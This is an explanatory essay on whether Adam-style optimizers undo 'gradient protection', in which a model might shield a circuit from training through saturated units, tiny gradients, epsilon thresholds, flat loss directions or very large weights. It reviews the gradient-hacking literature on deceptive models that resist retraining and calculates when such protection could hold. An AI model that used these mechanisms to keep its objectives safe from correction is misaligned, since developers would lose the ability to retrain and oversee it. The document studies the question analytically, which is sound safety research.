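# Do Adam-style optimizers defeat protection by tiny gradients?

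## Gradients, saturation and the Adam update

An optimizer is the rule a training program uses to change a neural network's parameters, the numbers that determine what the network computes. The most common is Adam, introduced in Kingma and Ba's *Adam* (2014), which *Clarifying Shampoo* (Eschenhagen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) calls the de facto standard for training neural networks. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so a parameter with very small gradients can move about as fast as one with large gradients. This matters for the idea in AI safety that part of a network might remain unchanged by training because hardly any gradient reaches it.

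### Loss, gradient and the SGD step

Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on a batch of examples. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the text that actually came next. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter. A parameter's entry, g, is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly and all the others stayed put. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each parameter θ against its gradient:

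θ ← θ − α·g

Here α is the learning rate, usually one number for the whole network. The method is "stochastic" because g is computed from a random batch rather than all the data. The step is proportional to g, so a parameter whose gradient is a thousand times smaller moves a thousand times less.

Networks consist of many functions applied one after another, and backpropagation finds the gradient with the chain rule. Riedmiller and Braun (1993), in *A Direct Adaptive Method for Faster Backpropagation Learning*, write it out for the weight w that connects neuron j to neuron i:

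∂E/∂w = ∂E/∂s · ∂s/∂net · ∂net/∂w

E is the loss, net is the weighted sum that arrives at neuron i, and s is the neuron's output. The first factor covers everything between the neuron and the loss, and the last is the signal that the weight multiplies. The middle factor is the slope of the neuron's activation function at its current input. If that slope is close to zero, so is the whole product, unless another factor is very large.

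For weights further back, the first factor includes the slopes of all the neurons in between, so one nearly flat function shrinks the gradient of every parameter that affects the loss only through it. It does not shrink the gradients of parameters closer to the output, and it only partly affects a parameter with a second route to the loss, because the contributions of separate routes add up.

### Saturation

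The standard example of a function that goes flat is the sigmoid, or logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Its derivative, σ(z)·(1 − σ(z)), peaks at 0.25 when z = 0. It falls to about 0.0066 at z = 5 and about 0.000045 at z = 10, some 5,500 times smaller than the peak. A function this close to its limit is saturated. The softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities that sum to one, saturates in the same way when one probability is nearly 1.

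Under SGD, saturation greatly slows a weight's movement. Suppose a weight feeds a sigmoid, the other two factors in the chain rule equal 1, and the learning rate is 0.01. If the gradient stays constant, the weight needs 400 steps to move by one unit when the sigmoid's input z is 0, and about 2.2 million when z = 10. Depth also shrinks gradients, even without saturation, because each sigmoid layer contributes a factor of at most 0.25. Ten layers multiply the gradient by less than one millionth, unless large weights compensate.

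Tiny gradients were a familiar practical problem for people who trained early networks. The lecture slides *Neural Networks for Machine Learning* (Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky, 2012) explain that if training starts with far too large a learning rate, the weights of the hidden units become very large, the derivatives for those units become tiny, and the error stops falling. The network is then usually on a plateau, which people often mistake for a local minimum.

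### Using the sign and not the size

Researchers were trying to stop small derivatives from stalling networks long before Adam. Riedmiller and Braun observed that in sigmoid networks the derivative shrinks exponentially with a weight's distance from the output, so the early layers learn slowly. Their algorithm, Rprop, ignores the size of the derivative and keeps a separate step size for each weight. After each pass through the training set, it compares the sign of the weight's derivative with the previous sign. If the signs agree, Rprop multiplies the step size by 1.2 and moves the weight by that amount in the direction opposite to the derivative's sign. If they differ, it halves the step size and undoes the previous step before moving the weight again. Weights near the input therefore have the same chance to learn as weights near the output.

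One test problem forces 12 patterns through a hidden layer of only two neurons. Rprop solved it in an average of 322 training passes, while ordinary backpropagation found no solution within 15,000. This is evidence that Rprop trains faster, but it doesn't directly test the claim about distant layers because the network is shallow.

The only other modification Riedmiller and Braun found useful was to clip the logistic function slightly short of its limits, so that its derivative could never be zero and no unit could get stuck. Rprop uses only the sign of the derivative, so it can act on a derivative of any size except zero, which gives the weight no step.

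Sign descent, the simplest relative of Rprop, moves every parameter by the same fixed amount against the sign of its gradient. Hinton and colleagues note that such updates quickly escape plateaus with tiny gradients. They also explain why sign descent fails on small random batches. If a weight's gradient is +0.1 on nine batches and −0.9 on the tenth, the average is zero and the weight should stay roughly where it is, but sign descent moves it nine steps one way and one step back.

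RMSprop, the remedy in the same lectures, divides the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. In the example, the divisor settles near 0.3, so the nine small gradients become about +0.33 each, the large one becomes −3, and they cancel again. Hinton and colleagues call RMSprop the mini-batch version of using only the gradient's sign. They wanted an optimizer that moves quickly in directions with "small but consistent gradients". A saturated part of a network might receive such gradients.

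### The Adam update

Adam adds a running average of the gradient itself to RMSprop's running average of the square, plus a correction for the first steps. For each parameter, at step number t, it does the following:

1. m ← β1·m + (1 − β1)·g. This is the first moment, a running average of the gradient.
2. v ← β2·v + (1 − β2)·g². This is the second moment, a running average of the squared gradient.
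3. m̂ = m/(1 − β1^t) and v̂ = v/(1 − β2^t). Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, and these divisions correct the bias.
4. θ ← θ − α·m̂/(√v̂ + ε). The parameter moves by the learning rate times the ratio of the two. The small constant ε (epsilon) prevents division by zero, and it also stops Adam from scaling gradients up to full size once they are no larger than ε.

The decay rates β1 and β2 set how long a gradient continues to affect m and v. Kingma and Ba recommend β1 = 0.9, β2 = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸, so m averages over about ten steps and v over about a thousand. These are still the defaults in PyTorch's *Adam*. Language-model developers often lower β2 to 0.95, which shortens v's average to about twenty steps. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) and *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) both report β1 = 0.9, β2 = 0.95 and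 ε = 10⁻⁸.

Both studies use AdamW, the usual variant for language models. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) defines it with the same two moments and bias correction as Adam. AdamW adds weight decay, a separate pull of each parameter towards zero that does not depend on the gradient.

Now let the gradient be the same number g at every step. Then m̂ = g and v̂ = g², and the change in the parameter is

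−α·g/(|g| + ε) ≈ −α·sign(g), as long as |g| is much larger than ε.

The size of g cancels out. Bias correction makes this true from the first step, where m is only 0.1·g but Adam divides it by 0.1. A full-size step is about as large as the learning rate. The table applies both rules to the three sigmoid derivatives above, with a learning rate of 0.001 for each rule and the other chain-rule factors again equal to 1.

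| Input to the sigmoid, z | Gradient g | SGD step | Adam step, constant g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.00025 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 0.0000066 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000000045 | 0.001 |

The gradient's size cancels even when the gradient is not constant. Kingma and Ba point out that multiplying all gradients by a positive constant c multiplies both m̂ and √v̂ by c, so their ratio stays the same. This scale invariance is exact when ε is zero. In *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, Bernstein and Newhouse (2024) make the link to the older methods explicit. If β1, β2 and ε are all zero, then m = g and v = g², and Adam is sign descent.

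With the running averages switched on, Adam does respond to something besides the sign, namely how consistent the gradient is. Eschenhagen and colleagues split the ratio m/√v into the sign of m and a factor between 0 and 1:

1/√(1 + r), where r = (v − m²)/m²

If m and v are good estimates of the true averages, r is the variance of the gradient across batches divided by the square of its mean, which is the inverse square of the signal-to-noise ratio. A parameter whose gradient has a standard deviation ten times its mean has r = 100 and takes steps of about a tenth of full size. Dividing all its gradients by a million doesn't change r. So a tiny, noisy gradient slows Adam down only as much as a large gradient with the same relative noise.

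Some newer optimizers, such as Shampoo and Muon, work on whole weight matrices. In tests by Eschenhagen and colleagues on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the best version of Shampoo reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 14.85, against 15.96 for AdamW. Unlike SGD, these methods are not sensitive to the overall size of the gradient. Muon, for instance, sets all the singular values of the averaged gradient matrix to one, so shrinking the whole matrix by a constant factor does not change the update. But Muon does not rescale each weight separately, so a single weight with a small gradient can still receive a small step when other weights in the matrix have larger gradients.

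### What protection by tiny gradients would mean

Gradient hacking is a model's hypothesised ability to influence how gradient-based training changes it, in service of its own objective. Evan Hubinger introduced the term in *Gradient hacking* (2019) to describe a model that has a different objective from the one its developers are training for and behaves deceptively to keep it. It is doubtful whether any model could do this, and *A scheme to credit hack policy gradient training* (2025) describes gradient hacking in pretraining as widely agreed to be very difficult.

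In Hubinger's own example, the model checks whether its objective still meets some criterion and fails badly if it does not, so any change to the objective raises the loss and gradient descent avoids it. Protection by tiny gradients would work in the opposite way. The loss would hardly respond to the parameters in question, so training would have almost no information about how to change them. Richard Ngo's *Gradient hacking: definitions and examples* (2022) briefly raises this idea for the early thoughts of recurrent models. The model could create this flatness itself, but it could also arise by accident, or developers could build it in to make a model hard to retrain.

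A protected circuit is the part of a network whose parameters must stay effectively unchanged during training for the protection to work, meaning that their combined updates are too small to alter what the circuit does. Under SGD, this depends on the size of the gradients, because no parameter can move further than the sum of its gradients' sizes, each multiplied by the learning rate.

A real training schedule shows how much the optimizer could matter. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026) describes a language model for European languages trained with AdamW for 270,000 steps, with the learning rate falling from 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁶ on a cosine schedule. Those learning rates add up to roughly 4.6. Under SGD with the same schedule, a parameter with a constant gradient of 0.000045 would move about 0.0002. Under Adam, leaving weight decay aside, it would move about 4.6, a very large change for a language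 model weight.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to SGD, because its users would choose a higher learning rate. But that rate must also suit the parameters with ordinary gradients, so under SGD the circuit would still change more slowly than the rest of the network, by the ratio of their gradients. A more serious weakness is that the calculation assumes a constant gradient. No real parameter receives the same gradient 270,000 times, and a saturated unit whose weights had moved that far might well no longer be saturated.

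The evidence therefore has to show whether, in real training, the gradients that reach a saturated circuit stay above ε and keep a steady enough sign for Adam's steps to add up to a change in what the circuit does. If they do, the gradients could protect the circuit only where they are exactly zero.

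## The claim that small gradients protect, and the replies to it

The earliest proposal for how a model could protect part of itself from training relied on a steep loss rather than a flat one. Hubinger's 2019 post imagines developers whose transparency tools can detect deceptive reasoning but are so resource-intensive that they run them only once, after training. A deceptive model that knew this would have a reason to steer training towards a version of itself that behaved the same way without the detectable reasoning. Hubinger suggested that the model could create a ridge in the loss landscape (the loss as a function of the parameters) by failing badly whenever its objective changed. He thought it would never actually have to fail, because each partial derivative treats the other parameters as fixed, and any such change to the objective would trigger the failure. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming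 AIs* (2023) classes this as "introspective goal-guarding".

### Why the threat of failure does not hold a parameter still

*Extremely naive gradient hacking doesn't work*, a post from December 2022, answers Hubinger's example with a basic fact about derivatives. Let a single parameter θ stand for the model's objective. For a small change h,

L(θ + h) ≈ L(θ) + h·L′(θ)

L(θ − h) ≈ L(θ) − h·L′(θ)

To first order, if the loss rises in one direction, it falls by the same amount in the opposite direction. SGD changes θ by −α·L′(θ), so θ stays fixed only if the partial derivative is zero. A collapse in performance some distance away has no effect, because backpropagation computes the slope at the current point. The argument assumes a differentiable loss, which modern networks nearly have. The common ReLU activation, for example, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged,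 so its only kink is at zero. According to the same post, Hubinger wrote in a November 2022 email that he no longer endorsed the example.

Ngo had raised a related objection in *Thoughts on gradient hacking* (2021). Suppose training is strengthening some trait and the model tries to stop this by failing at its task. If it fails only once the trait passes a sharp threshold, the gradient keeps pointing towards the threshold until a step crosses it. The model then fails, is pushed back below the threshold and crosses it again. If it fails a little more as the trait grows, the loss from failing eventually offsets the gain from the trait, and the trait stays roughly where it is. But the model is then always failing slightly, so gradient descent tends to weaken either its commitment to fail or its ability to notice changes.

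Hubinger replied that he was mainly worried about deceptive models with almost perfect loss. Such a model would only have to resist random drift and the general biases of training, and he thought gradual failure would work for that. Ngo doubted that this case mattered much, since real environments are too complex for perfect scores and developers can keep setting harder tasks.

The optimizer affects how long a gradual penalty can last. Suppose that raising θ by one unit lowers the ordinary loss by b, and that the model adds a penalty of strength a:

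L = −b·θ + a·θ²/2

Under either optimizer θ ends up near b/a, so a strong penalty keeps it close to zero. But the gradient of the loss with respect to a is θ²/2, which is never negative, so training can only weaken the penalty. With b = 0.01 and a = 10, that gradient is 0.0000005. At a learning rate of 0.001, SGD would take about 6.7 billion steps to reduce a from 10 to 1, and Adam roughly 10,000. In a real network, many parameters would jointly determine the strength of the penalty, and they would also affect the loss in other ways. Still, the example suggests that the mechanism behind even a steep penalty can depend on tiny gradients for its protection.

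### Gradient protection and its difficulties

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who worked with Hubinger on the subject, distinguished steering the gradient from a more modest scheme he called gradient protection, in which the model only keeps the gradient at zero for some part of the network. Shimi thought this was significantly easier than steering, especially for a small part.

For this scheme to work, the model must still know the right answer, so that it can fail on purpose, and know that gradient descent is training it. It must also compute the current values of the protected weights, compare them with their original values, and fail by an amount that grows smoothly with the difference. The comparison is the weak point because, if the network stores a copy of the original weights, a change that moves the copy and the protected weights together is not penalised, and the scheme favours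 such changes. The same applies if the network recomputes the original values. Shimi could not say which way gradient descent would go, and tentatively concluded that gradient hacking is very hard and perhaps of limited power.

Redundancy might avoid the need for a comparison. A commenter on Leo Gao's *Obstacles to gradient hacking* (2021) proposed two pieces of logic that each produce the behaviour to be protected. Changing a weight in only one piece then doesn't change the output, so every weight in both should have a gradient close to zero.

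One reply in the thread was an attempted proof that this cannot work. Let C(f₁, f₂) combine the outputs of the two copies, and suppose it passes no gradient to either copy when they agree. Then C(x, x) has zero slope for every x, so it is constant, and the copies cannot influence the network as long as they agree. The commenter objected that the proposal had no such combining function, because each piece could interfere with a different part of the network. The proof also rules out only gradients that are exactly zero whatever value the copies agree on, not the small nonzero gradients that Adam would enlarge.

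### Flat regions as a refuge

Gao came closer to the idea that flat regions protect in *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* (October 2021). Developers usually stop training large models before the loss has finished falling, because training to the end is not the best use of their compute. A model might still be in a region of very slow progress when training stops, and it might behave quite differently there than at the minimum it was approaching. Gao also mentioned activation functions with many saturated regions as a way to construct bad stationary points by hand, but thought them unlikely to matter in reasonable architectures.

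Beren Millidge made the argument about flat regions explicit in *Gradient hacking extremely difficult* (2023). The post mostly argues that a gradient hacker could not survive ideal gradient descent for long. If a subnetwork makes the output worse, training simultaneously changes its internal workings, its inputs, its outputs and the parts of the network that respond to it. But Millidge makes an exception for an "extremely flat region of poor conditioning", where a gradient hacker might survive for an entire training run. He writes that better preconditioners or second-order methods could remove this protection because they make training much less sensitive to local conditioning. A slightly longer version, Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), adds that better optimizers reduce the slack that a gradient hacker could exploit, though neither version mentions Adam.

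Millidge bases his view on informal evidence. He tried to build toy gradient hackers by hand and failed, which he says might reflect his own lack of ingenuity. He also restricts his argument to training on data that the model cannot influence, which excludes reinforcement learning.

Millidge lists other departures from ideal gradient descent that might provide protection. Contributions from different examples in a batch might cancel, and some architectures contain operations that block gradients. Developers also clip gradients, which limits the size of an update, so extremely large weights might take very many steps to change significantly. Adam doesn't solve the problem of large weights, because its step is about as large as the learning rate regardless of the weight's size. At a learning rate of 0.001, a weight of 100,000 needs a million full-size steps to change by 1%. Millidge expects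 developers to be able to detect all these forms of protection except perhaps cancellation. For instance, they could find regions of bad curvature by inspecting the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.

### Preconditioning, and what Adam does of it

Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes, and a loss is poorly conditioned when its curvature is much greater in some directions than in others. Take

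L = ½·(100·x² + 0.001·y²)

The steep direction limits the learning rate, α. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022) explains that gradient descent is unstable where the curvature in any direction exceeds a threshold. For plain gradient descent the threshold is 2/α, so here α must stay below 0.02. At α = 0.01, each step reduces y by one part in 100,000, and halving it takes about 69,000 steps. A circuit that depended on y would be quite safe in a short training run.

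A preconditioner is a matrix P that rescales the gradient before the step:

θ ← θ − α·P·g

Newton's method, the standard second-order method, uses the inverse of the Hessian as P. With α = 1, it reaches the minimum of this loss in one step. Adam is a diagonal preconditioner. Its P has 1/(√v̂ + ε) for each parameter on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and Adam multiplies this P by the averaged gradient m̂ instead of g. Starting from y = 1 with a learning rate of 0.001, Adam halves y in about 600 steps. So Millidge's remark applies to Adam, but with two qualifications.

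Adam's preconditioner measures the size of recent gradients, not curvature. This can be an advantage in a saturated region. If the loss is the sigmoid σ(z) and z = 10, training should lower z. The gradient is about 0.000045 and the curvature about −0.000045. Newton's method divides the gradient by the curvature and moves z up by 1, further into saturation. Adam always divides by a positive number, so a steady gradient moves z down. Practical second-order methods often replace the Hessian with an approximation that is never negative, but second-order information alone does not guarantee an escape from a plateau.

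The other qualification is that a diagonal matrix rescales individual parameters, not combinations of them. Suppose the loss is steep in x + y and almost flat in x − y. Both parameters then receive large gradients from the steep direction, and Adam divides their updates by the typical size of those gradients. If the gradients fluctuate around zero with a typical size of 1, while the flat direction contributes a steady 0.001 to x and −0.001 to y, Adam moves the parameters along the flat direction at about a thousandth of full speed. A circuit could therefore lie along a flat direction of the loss even though none of its parameters has small gradients, and Adam's rescaling would do little to change it.

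### Millidge's five properties under Adam

Millidge attributes the strength of ideal gradient descent to five properties. Adam keeps some of them and loses others.

1. Gradient descent updates all parameters simultaneously and independently. Adam does too. It uses the same backward pass and rescales each parameter by that parameter's own history, so a circuit with a differentiable path to the loss still cannot opt out.

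2. It is maximal, meaning that it moves in the direction of steepest descent. Adam does not, at least in the ordinary sense. For a gradient of (1, 0.001), equal steps in both parameters lower the loss by about 29% less than a steepest-descent step of the same length. Equal steps are steepest descent only under a different measure of distance, one that limits the largest change to any single parameter.

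3. It is stateless, so earlier batches do not affect the current step except through the parameters. Adam has memory, because m and v carry past gradients forward. It would be stateless only with both decay rates at zero, where it comes close to sign descent.

4. It uses only first derivatives. So does Adam, since v averages squared first derivatives. A tripwire that depends on how two parameters interact therefore does not deter either method.

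5. It computes the slope for an infinitesimal change, whatever the size of the actual step. This is true of Adam as well, but Adam takes much larger steps than SGD across flat ground, so it is more likely to run over a cliff that the slope gave no sign of.

Millidge argues that steepest descent leaves no slack, and that methods which merely find some downhill direction, such as genetic algorithms, are easier to hack. Adam is hard to reconcile with this reasoning, because it removes some of the protection in flat regions by giving up steepest descent. That protection exists because steepest descent gives most of the movement to parameters with large gradients. Adam's memory may open new gaps, though, since a large past gradient keeps v high and shrinks later steps. A model still gets no credit for its past losses, because Adam stores only gradients.

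### The Adam argument

The case against protection by tiny gradients can now be set out as five premises and a conclusion:

1. The gradients that reach the protected circuit are small but not exactly zero.
2. They are well above ε.
3. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by its own recent size, so a small gradient with a steady sign produces a full-size step.
4. The circuit's gradients keep a steady enough sign from batch to batch.
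5. The resulting steps add up to a change in what the circuit does before training ends.

Therefore, tiny gradients do not protect the circuit from Adam.

The premise that the gradients are nonzero holds only if gradients can flow from the loss back to the circuit on at least some training examples, and the arithmetic is precise enough not to round them to zero. Gao's *Obstacles to gradient hacking* lists several ways to block that flow. Whether the gradients exceed ε depends on the training setup as well as the circuit, since dividing the loss by a constant shrinks every gradient without changing ε.

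The rescaling follows from algebra, but only if v reflects the present small gradients and not earlier large ones. The optimizer must also rescale each parameter separately, which Muon does not do.

The gradient's sign stays steady only if changing the circuit in one direction consistently lowers the training loss. If the circuit does not increase that loss, as in Hubinger's reply about perfect loss, its gradients may be mostly noise. Adam would then enlarge random movement, which might damage the circuit but would not correct it.

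The premise about accumulated change is the hardest to establish by argument, because it requires the weights to be small enough for steps of this size to matter and the steps to lead out of the flat region. If lowering the loss means pushing a saturated unit further towards its limit, Adam will make the saturation worse. The gradient can also vanish or change sign along the way. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation* cites research on tamper-resistant models as evidence of how well a circuit can withstand fine-tuning in practice.

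No one states this argument in full in Millidge's post or in the discussions of the posts by Hubinger, Ngo and Gao. One commenter on *Thoughts on gradient hacking* suggested occasionally using Newton's method or other higher-order methods, which might detect and remove mechanisms that gradient descent misses. This is close to Millidge's point about second-order methods, but the commenter didn't mention the rescaling that most developers already use.

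*Meta learning to gradient hack* (Pope, 2021) comes closest to testing the claim. Pope searched for starting weights that would make a small four-layer network output a constant and keep doing so when retrained to output sin(x). The search differentiated through the retraining process and adjusted the starting weights over 100,000 cycles. An ordinary network's output began to bend towards the sine curve within 10 steps of retraining. The optimized network's output stayed flat for all 70 steps, but it fell from about 1.68 to about 1 because nothing protected the final layer's bias.

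Pope first suspected the weights, some of which exceeded 100,000. After Hubinger asked whether longer training would help, Pope tried 10,000 steps with a learning rate 10,000 times higher, a penalty on large weights, and Rprop, which uses only the sign of the derivative. The network still did not learn the sine, because the inputs to the last set of ReLUs were all negative. Those units output zero for every input to the network and passed back a gradient of exactly zero, so Rprop had no sign to use.

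The result is therefore no evidence that tiny gradients can protect a layer from an optimizer like Adam, because the gradients in the blocked layers were zero. Gao pointed out in the comments that this kind of protection is nearly useless to a model, since a ReLU that blocks the gradient also blocks all information, and the model can protect only parts that it isn't using during training. A sigmoid-like unit could pass on one bit, depending on which end it was saturated at, and still be protected. Gao dismissed this possibility because hardly anyone uses such activations any more. But the slope of a saturated sigmoid is small rather than zero, at least until it is rounded to zero, so this is the case in which Rprop or Adam could have made a difference, and Pope's experiment did not test it.

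## Theory: steady small gradients and the epsilon threshold

Pope's experiment left out the saturated sigmoid, but that case is simple enough to calculate. The calculation assumes that the gradient has no noise and never changes sign. These conditions favour Adam, and under them the absolute size of a constant gradient affects the update only through ε.

### Where ε takes over

Recall that under Adam a constant gradient g moves its parameter against the gradient by

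α·g/(|g| + ε)

This is a fraction |g|/(|g| + ε) of a full-size step, and the fraction is one half when |g| = ε. The table gives the fraction for the default ε, for a much smaller ε, and for a variant of Adam that adds ε inside the square root.

| Gradient | ε = 10⁻⁸ | ε = 10⁻¹⁵ | ε = 10⁻⁸ inside the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 99.99% | over 99.99% | 71% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 99% | over 99.99% | 1% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 50% | over 99.99% | 0.01% |
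| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1% | over 99.99% | 0.0001% |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.01% | 99.9% | 0.000001% |

For gradients far below ε, Adam's denominator is almost equal to ε, so the step is about (α/ε)·g. The step is then proportional to the gradient, as in SGD, but with α = 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁸ the effective learning rate is 100,000. A constant gradient of 10⁻¹⁰ moves the parameter by 10⁻⁵ per step, while SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 would move it by 10⁻¹¹. So ε shrinks Adam's steps, but at these settings they remain a million times larger than SGD's however small the gradient becomes.

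The last column matters because implementations differ. Kingma and Ba add ε to √v̂, but some papers and programs add it to v̂ before taking the square root. The fraction is then |g|/√(g² + ε), which raises the threshold from ε to √ε, or 10⁻⁴ for the default value. *EAdam Optimizer* (2020) adds ε to v itself at every step, so it accumulates. With β2 = 0.999, the accumulated amount is 1,000 times ε, and the threshold is about 0.003.

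Kingma and Ba also give a more efficient version of Adam that adds ε before bias correction. This is equivalent to dividing ε by √(1 − β2^t), so the threshold starts at about 32 times ε and falls to ε over a few thousand steps. Reporting that a model used ε = 10⁻⁸ is therefore not enough to determine the threshold without also reporting where ε is added.

Developers can also change the ε threshold. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (Orvieto and Gower, 2025) reports similar validation perplexity for language models trained with AdamW at every ε tested between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵. But perplexity measures the whole model, so the result doesn't show whether parameters with tiny gradients moved differently.

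*On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) notes that ε tends to be larger in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning. It also shows, in a small example, that raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻² can stabilise training by avoiding division by small numbers. The same change would make Adam treat a gradient of 10⁻⁴ much as SGD does. Whether gradients in large models fall below the usual thresholds has to be measured.

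Some evidence suggests that the noise-free case is relevant to real networks. In *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*, Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023) increased the batch size until each step used almost the entire dataset. Adam's advantage over SGD on language tasks did not shrink, and sign descent with momentum closed most of the gap between them. This fits the formula above, which is sign descent for any constant gradient well above ε, although the experiments compared training loss rather than the movement of particular parameters.

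### Escaping from a saturated sigmoid

Suppose the trained parameter is the sigmoid's input (pre-activation) z, and the loss is σ(z). The upstream gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to the sigmoid's output) is then 1, and training should lower z. For large z, the gradient with respect to z is very close to e^−z.

Under SGD, each step lowers z by α·e^−z, which lowers e^z by about α. At z = 15, e^z is about 3.3 million, so with a learning rate of α = 0.1, SGD takes about 33 million steps to bring z down to 0. The first half of those steps only lowers z from 15 to 14.3.

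Adam's default learning rate is 0.001, a hundred times lower. But the gradient at z = 15 is 3.1 × 10⁻⁷, about 31 times ε, so the first steps are already 97% of the learning rate. Adam therefore takes about 15/0.001, or 15,000, steps to move z by 15.

Adding up the steps from any starting point z gives Adam's escape time:

T ≈ (z + ε·e^z)/α

The first term is the time at full speed, and the second is the delay that ε causes. The formula assumes that m stays close to the current gradient and √v to its magnitude. The table applies the formula to several depths of saturation.

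| Starting z | Gradient | SGD, rate 0.1 | Adam, ε = 10⁻⁸ | Adam, ε = 10⁻¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 220,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 15 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 33 million | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.9 billion | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| 25 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 720 billion | 745,000 | 25,000 |
| 30 | 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 107 trillion | 107 million | 30,000 |

These figures assume exact arithmetic, and a computer might round some of the gradients to zero. Without such rounding, a unit at z = 15 or 20 is safe from SGD in any realistic training run but has almost no protection from Adam. With the default ε, substantial protection begins between z = 20 and z = 25.

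The point at which the gradient equals ε follows from setting G·e^−z = ε, where G is the upstream gradient:

z ≈ ln(G/ε)

The threshold is 18.4 for G = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁸. An upstream gradient of 0.001 lowers it to 11.5, and placing ε inside the root, with G = 1, lowers it to 9.2. The threshold depends on the logarithm of ε, so each tenfold reduction of ε adds only 2.3. Cutting ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁵ would raise the threshold from 18.4 to 34.5, and a circuit could make up the difference by multiplying the weights that feed the sigmoid by about 1.9. Reducing ε would therefore free units that are already moderately saturated, but it is a weak defence against a circuit that can saturate itself further.

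Adam would also take a long time to saturate the unit this deeply. If the loss fell as z rose, the gradient would have the same size and the opposite sign, so with the default ε Adam would need 107 million steps to push z from 0 to 30, the same number as to bring it back. A unit protected by ε is therefore unlikely to have become so saturated through this one parameter. It would need unusually large weights, many inputs that push z in the same direction, or someone to set z that high deliberately.

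### When the gradient grows or shrinks

The estimate of 15,000 steps is too high for Adam's default decay rates. As z falls, the gradient grows by about 0.1% per step. The second moment averages over about a thousand steps, so √v̂ lags behind the current gradient, and dividing by it produces steps larger than α.

Fernández-Hernández, Pérez-Corral and colleagues (2026), in *Why Adam Works Better with β1 = β2*, worked out the size of this effect. They treat Adam as a continuous process in which the gradient changes slowly and never reaches zero. If δ is the gradient's relative growth per step, then

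m/√v ≈ sign(g)·(1 + (τ2 − τ1)·δ)

Here τ1 and τ2 are the memory lengths of the two averages, about 10 and 1,000 steps by default. The term with δ disappears if and only if τ1 = τ2, or equivalently β1 = β2. Fernández-Hernández and colleagues call Adam "gradient scale invariant of first order" in that case.

This property is stricter than the scale invariance Kingma and Ba described, which holds for any decay rates. The 2026 result concerns a gradient whose scale changes during training, and Adam responds to such a change when its decay rates are unequal.

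For the escaping sigmoid, δ is at least 0.001, so the correction is about as large as the full-size step and the approximation is inaccurate. Calculating the two averages directly for an exponentially growing gradient gives a steady speed of about 2.3 times the learning rate, so Adam escapes from z = 15 in roughly half the 15,000 steps. With β2 = 0.95, as in many language models, the steps exceed the learning rate by only about 1%, and the simple estimate is nearly right.

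Adam's speed also has an upper limit. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) uses a lemma showing that the ratio of m to √v cannot exceed about 7.3 at the default decay rates, whatever the past gradients were.

If a circuit slowly becomes more saturated, its gradient shrinks and δ is negative. When the gradient falls by 0.01% per step, Adam's steps are about 90% of full size with the default decay rates and 99.9% with β2 = 0.95. A slow decline therefore provides hardly any protection, but this conclusion does not apply to a sudden drop.

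Fernández-Hernández and colleagues also trained six combinations of network and dataset with decay rates of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, and measured how much the size of Adam's update fluctuated. For a small language model trained on WikiText with β1 = 0.9, the fluctuation was 0.63 when β2 was also 0.9, 1.06 when it was 0.99 and 1.15 when it was 0.999. In each combination, equal decay rates gave the smoothest updates in at least 75% of the comparisons.

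The experiments are good evidence for the predicted effect on the update as a whole, but they did not isolate parameters with very small gradients. The theory also requires gradients well above ε. Fernández-Hernández and colleagues show that a positive ε adds an error of about ε/|g|, so the invariance fails for gradients below ε even when β1 = β2.

### A full-size step is absolute, not relative

The length of a full-size step does not depend on the parameter's current value, which Kingma and Ba regard as an advantage. They describe the limit on the step as a trust region around the current parameters, which makes it easier to choose α when developers know roughly how far away good solutions are. The drawback is that very large weights change slowly relative to their size.

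For example, full-size steps in one direction over the whole Bielik schedule could change a weight of 0.02 by 230 times its value, but a weight of 1,000 by less than half a percent.

This suggests that a small input and a large weight can also protect a saturated unit. Suppose the unit has a single input of 0.015 and a weight of 1,000, so that z is 15. With α = 0.001, the weight needs a million full-size steps to reach zero. The weight's gradient is also smaller than the sigmoid's slope, because the chain rule multiplies the slope by the input. The gradient starts at about 4.6 × 10⁻⁹, which is below the default ε, so the first steps are only about a third of full size.

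But the chain rule also makes the gradient 1,000 times larger as it passes back to whatever produces the input. If a trainable bias sets the input directly, its gradient is about 0.0003, and each full-size Adam step of 0.001 changes z by 1. Adam brings the unit out of saturation in about 15 steps, and even SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 takes only about 33. A very large weight can therefore be protected while making the unit's behaviour more fragile, unless the parameters that produce its input are protected too.

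Most units in large networks have many inputs, and this makes Adam much faster than the one-parameter example suggests. For example, a unit with 4,096 inputs, each equal to 1, and weights of about 0.0037 again has z = 15. Every weight receives a gradient of 3.1 × 10⁻⁷. One Adam step lowers each weight by about 0.001 and the sum by about 4, so four steps are enough. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, closer to those used for Bielik, the unit would need about 370 steps.

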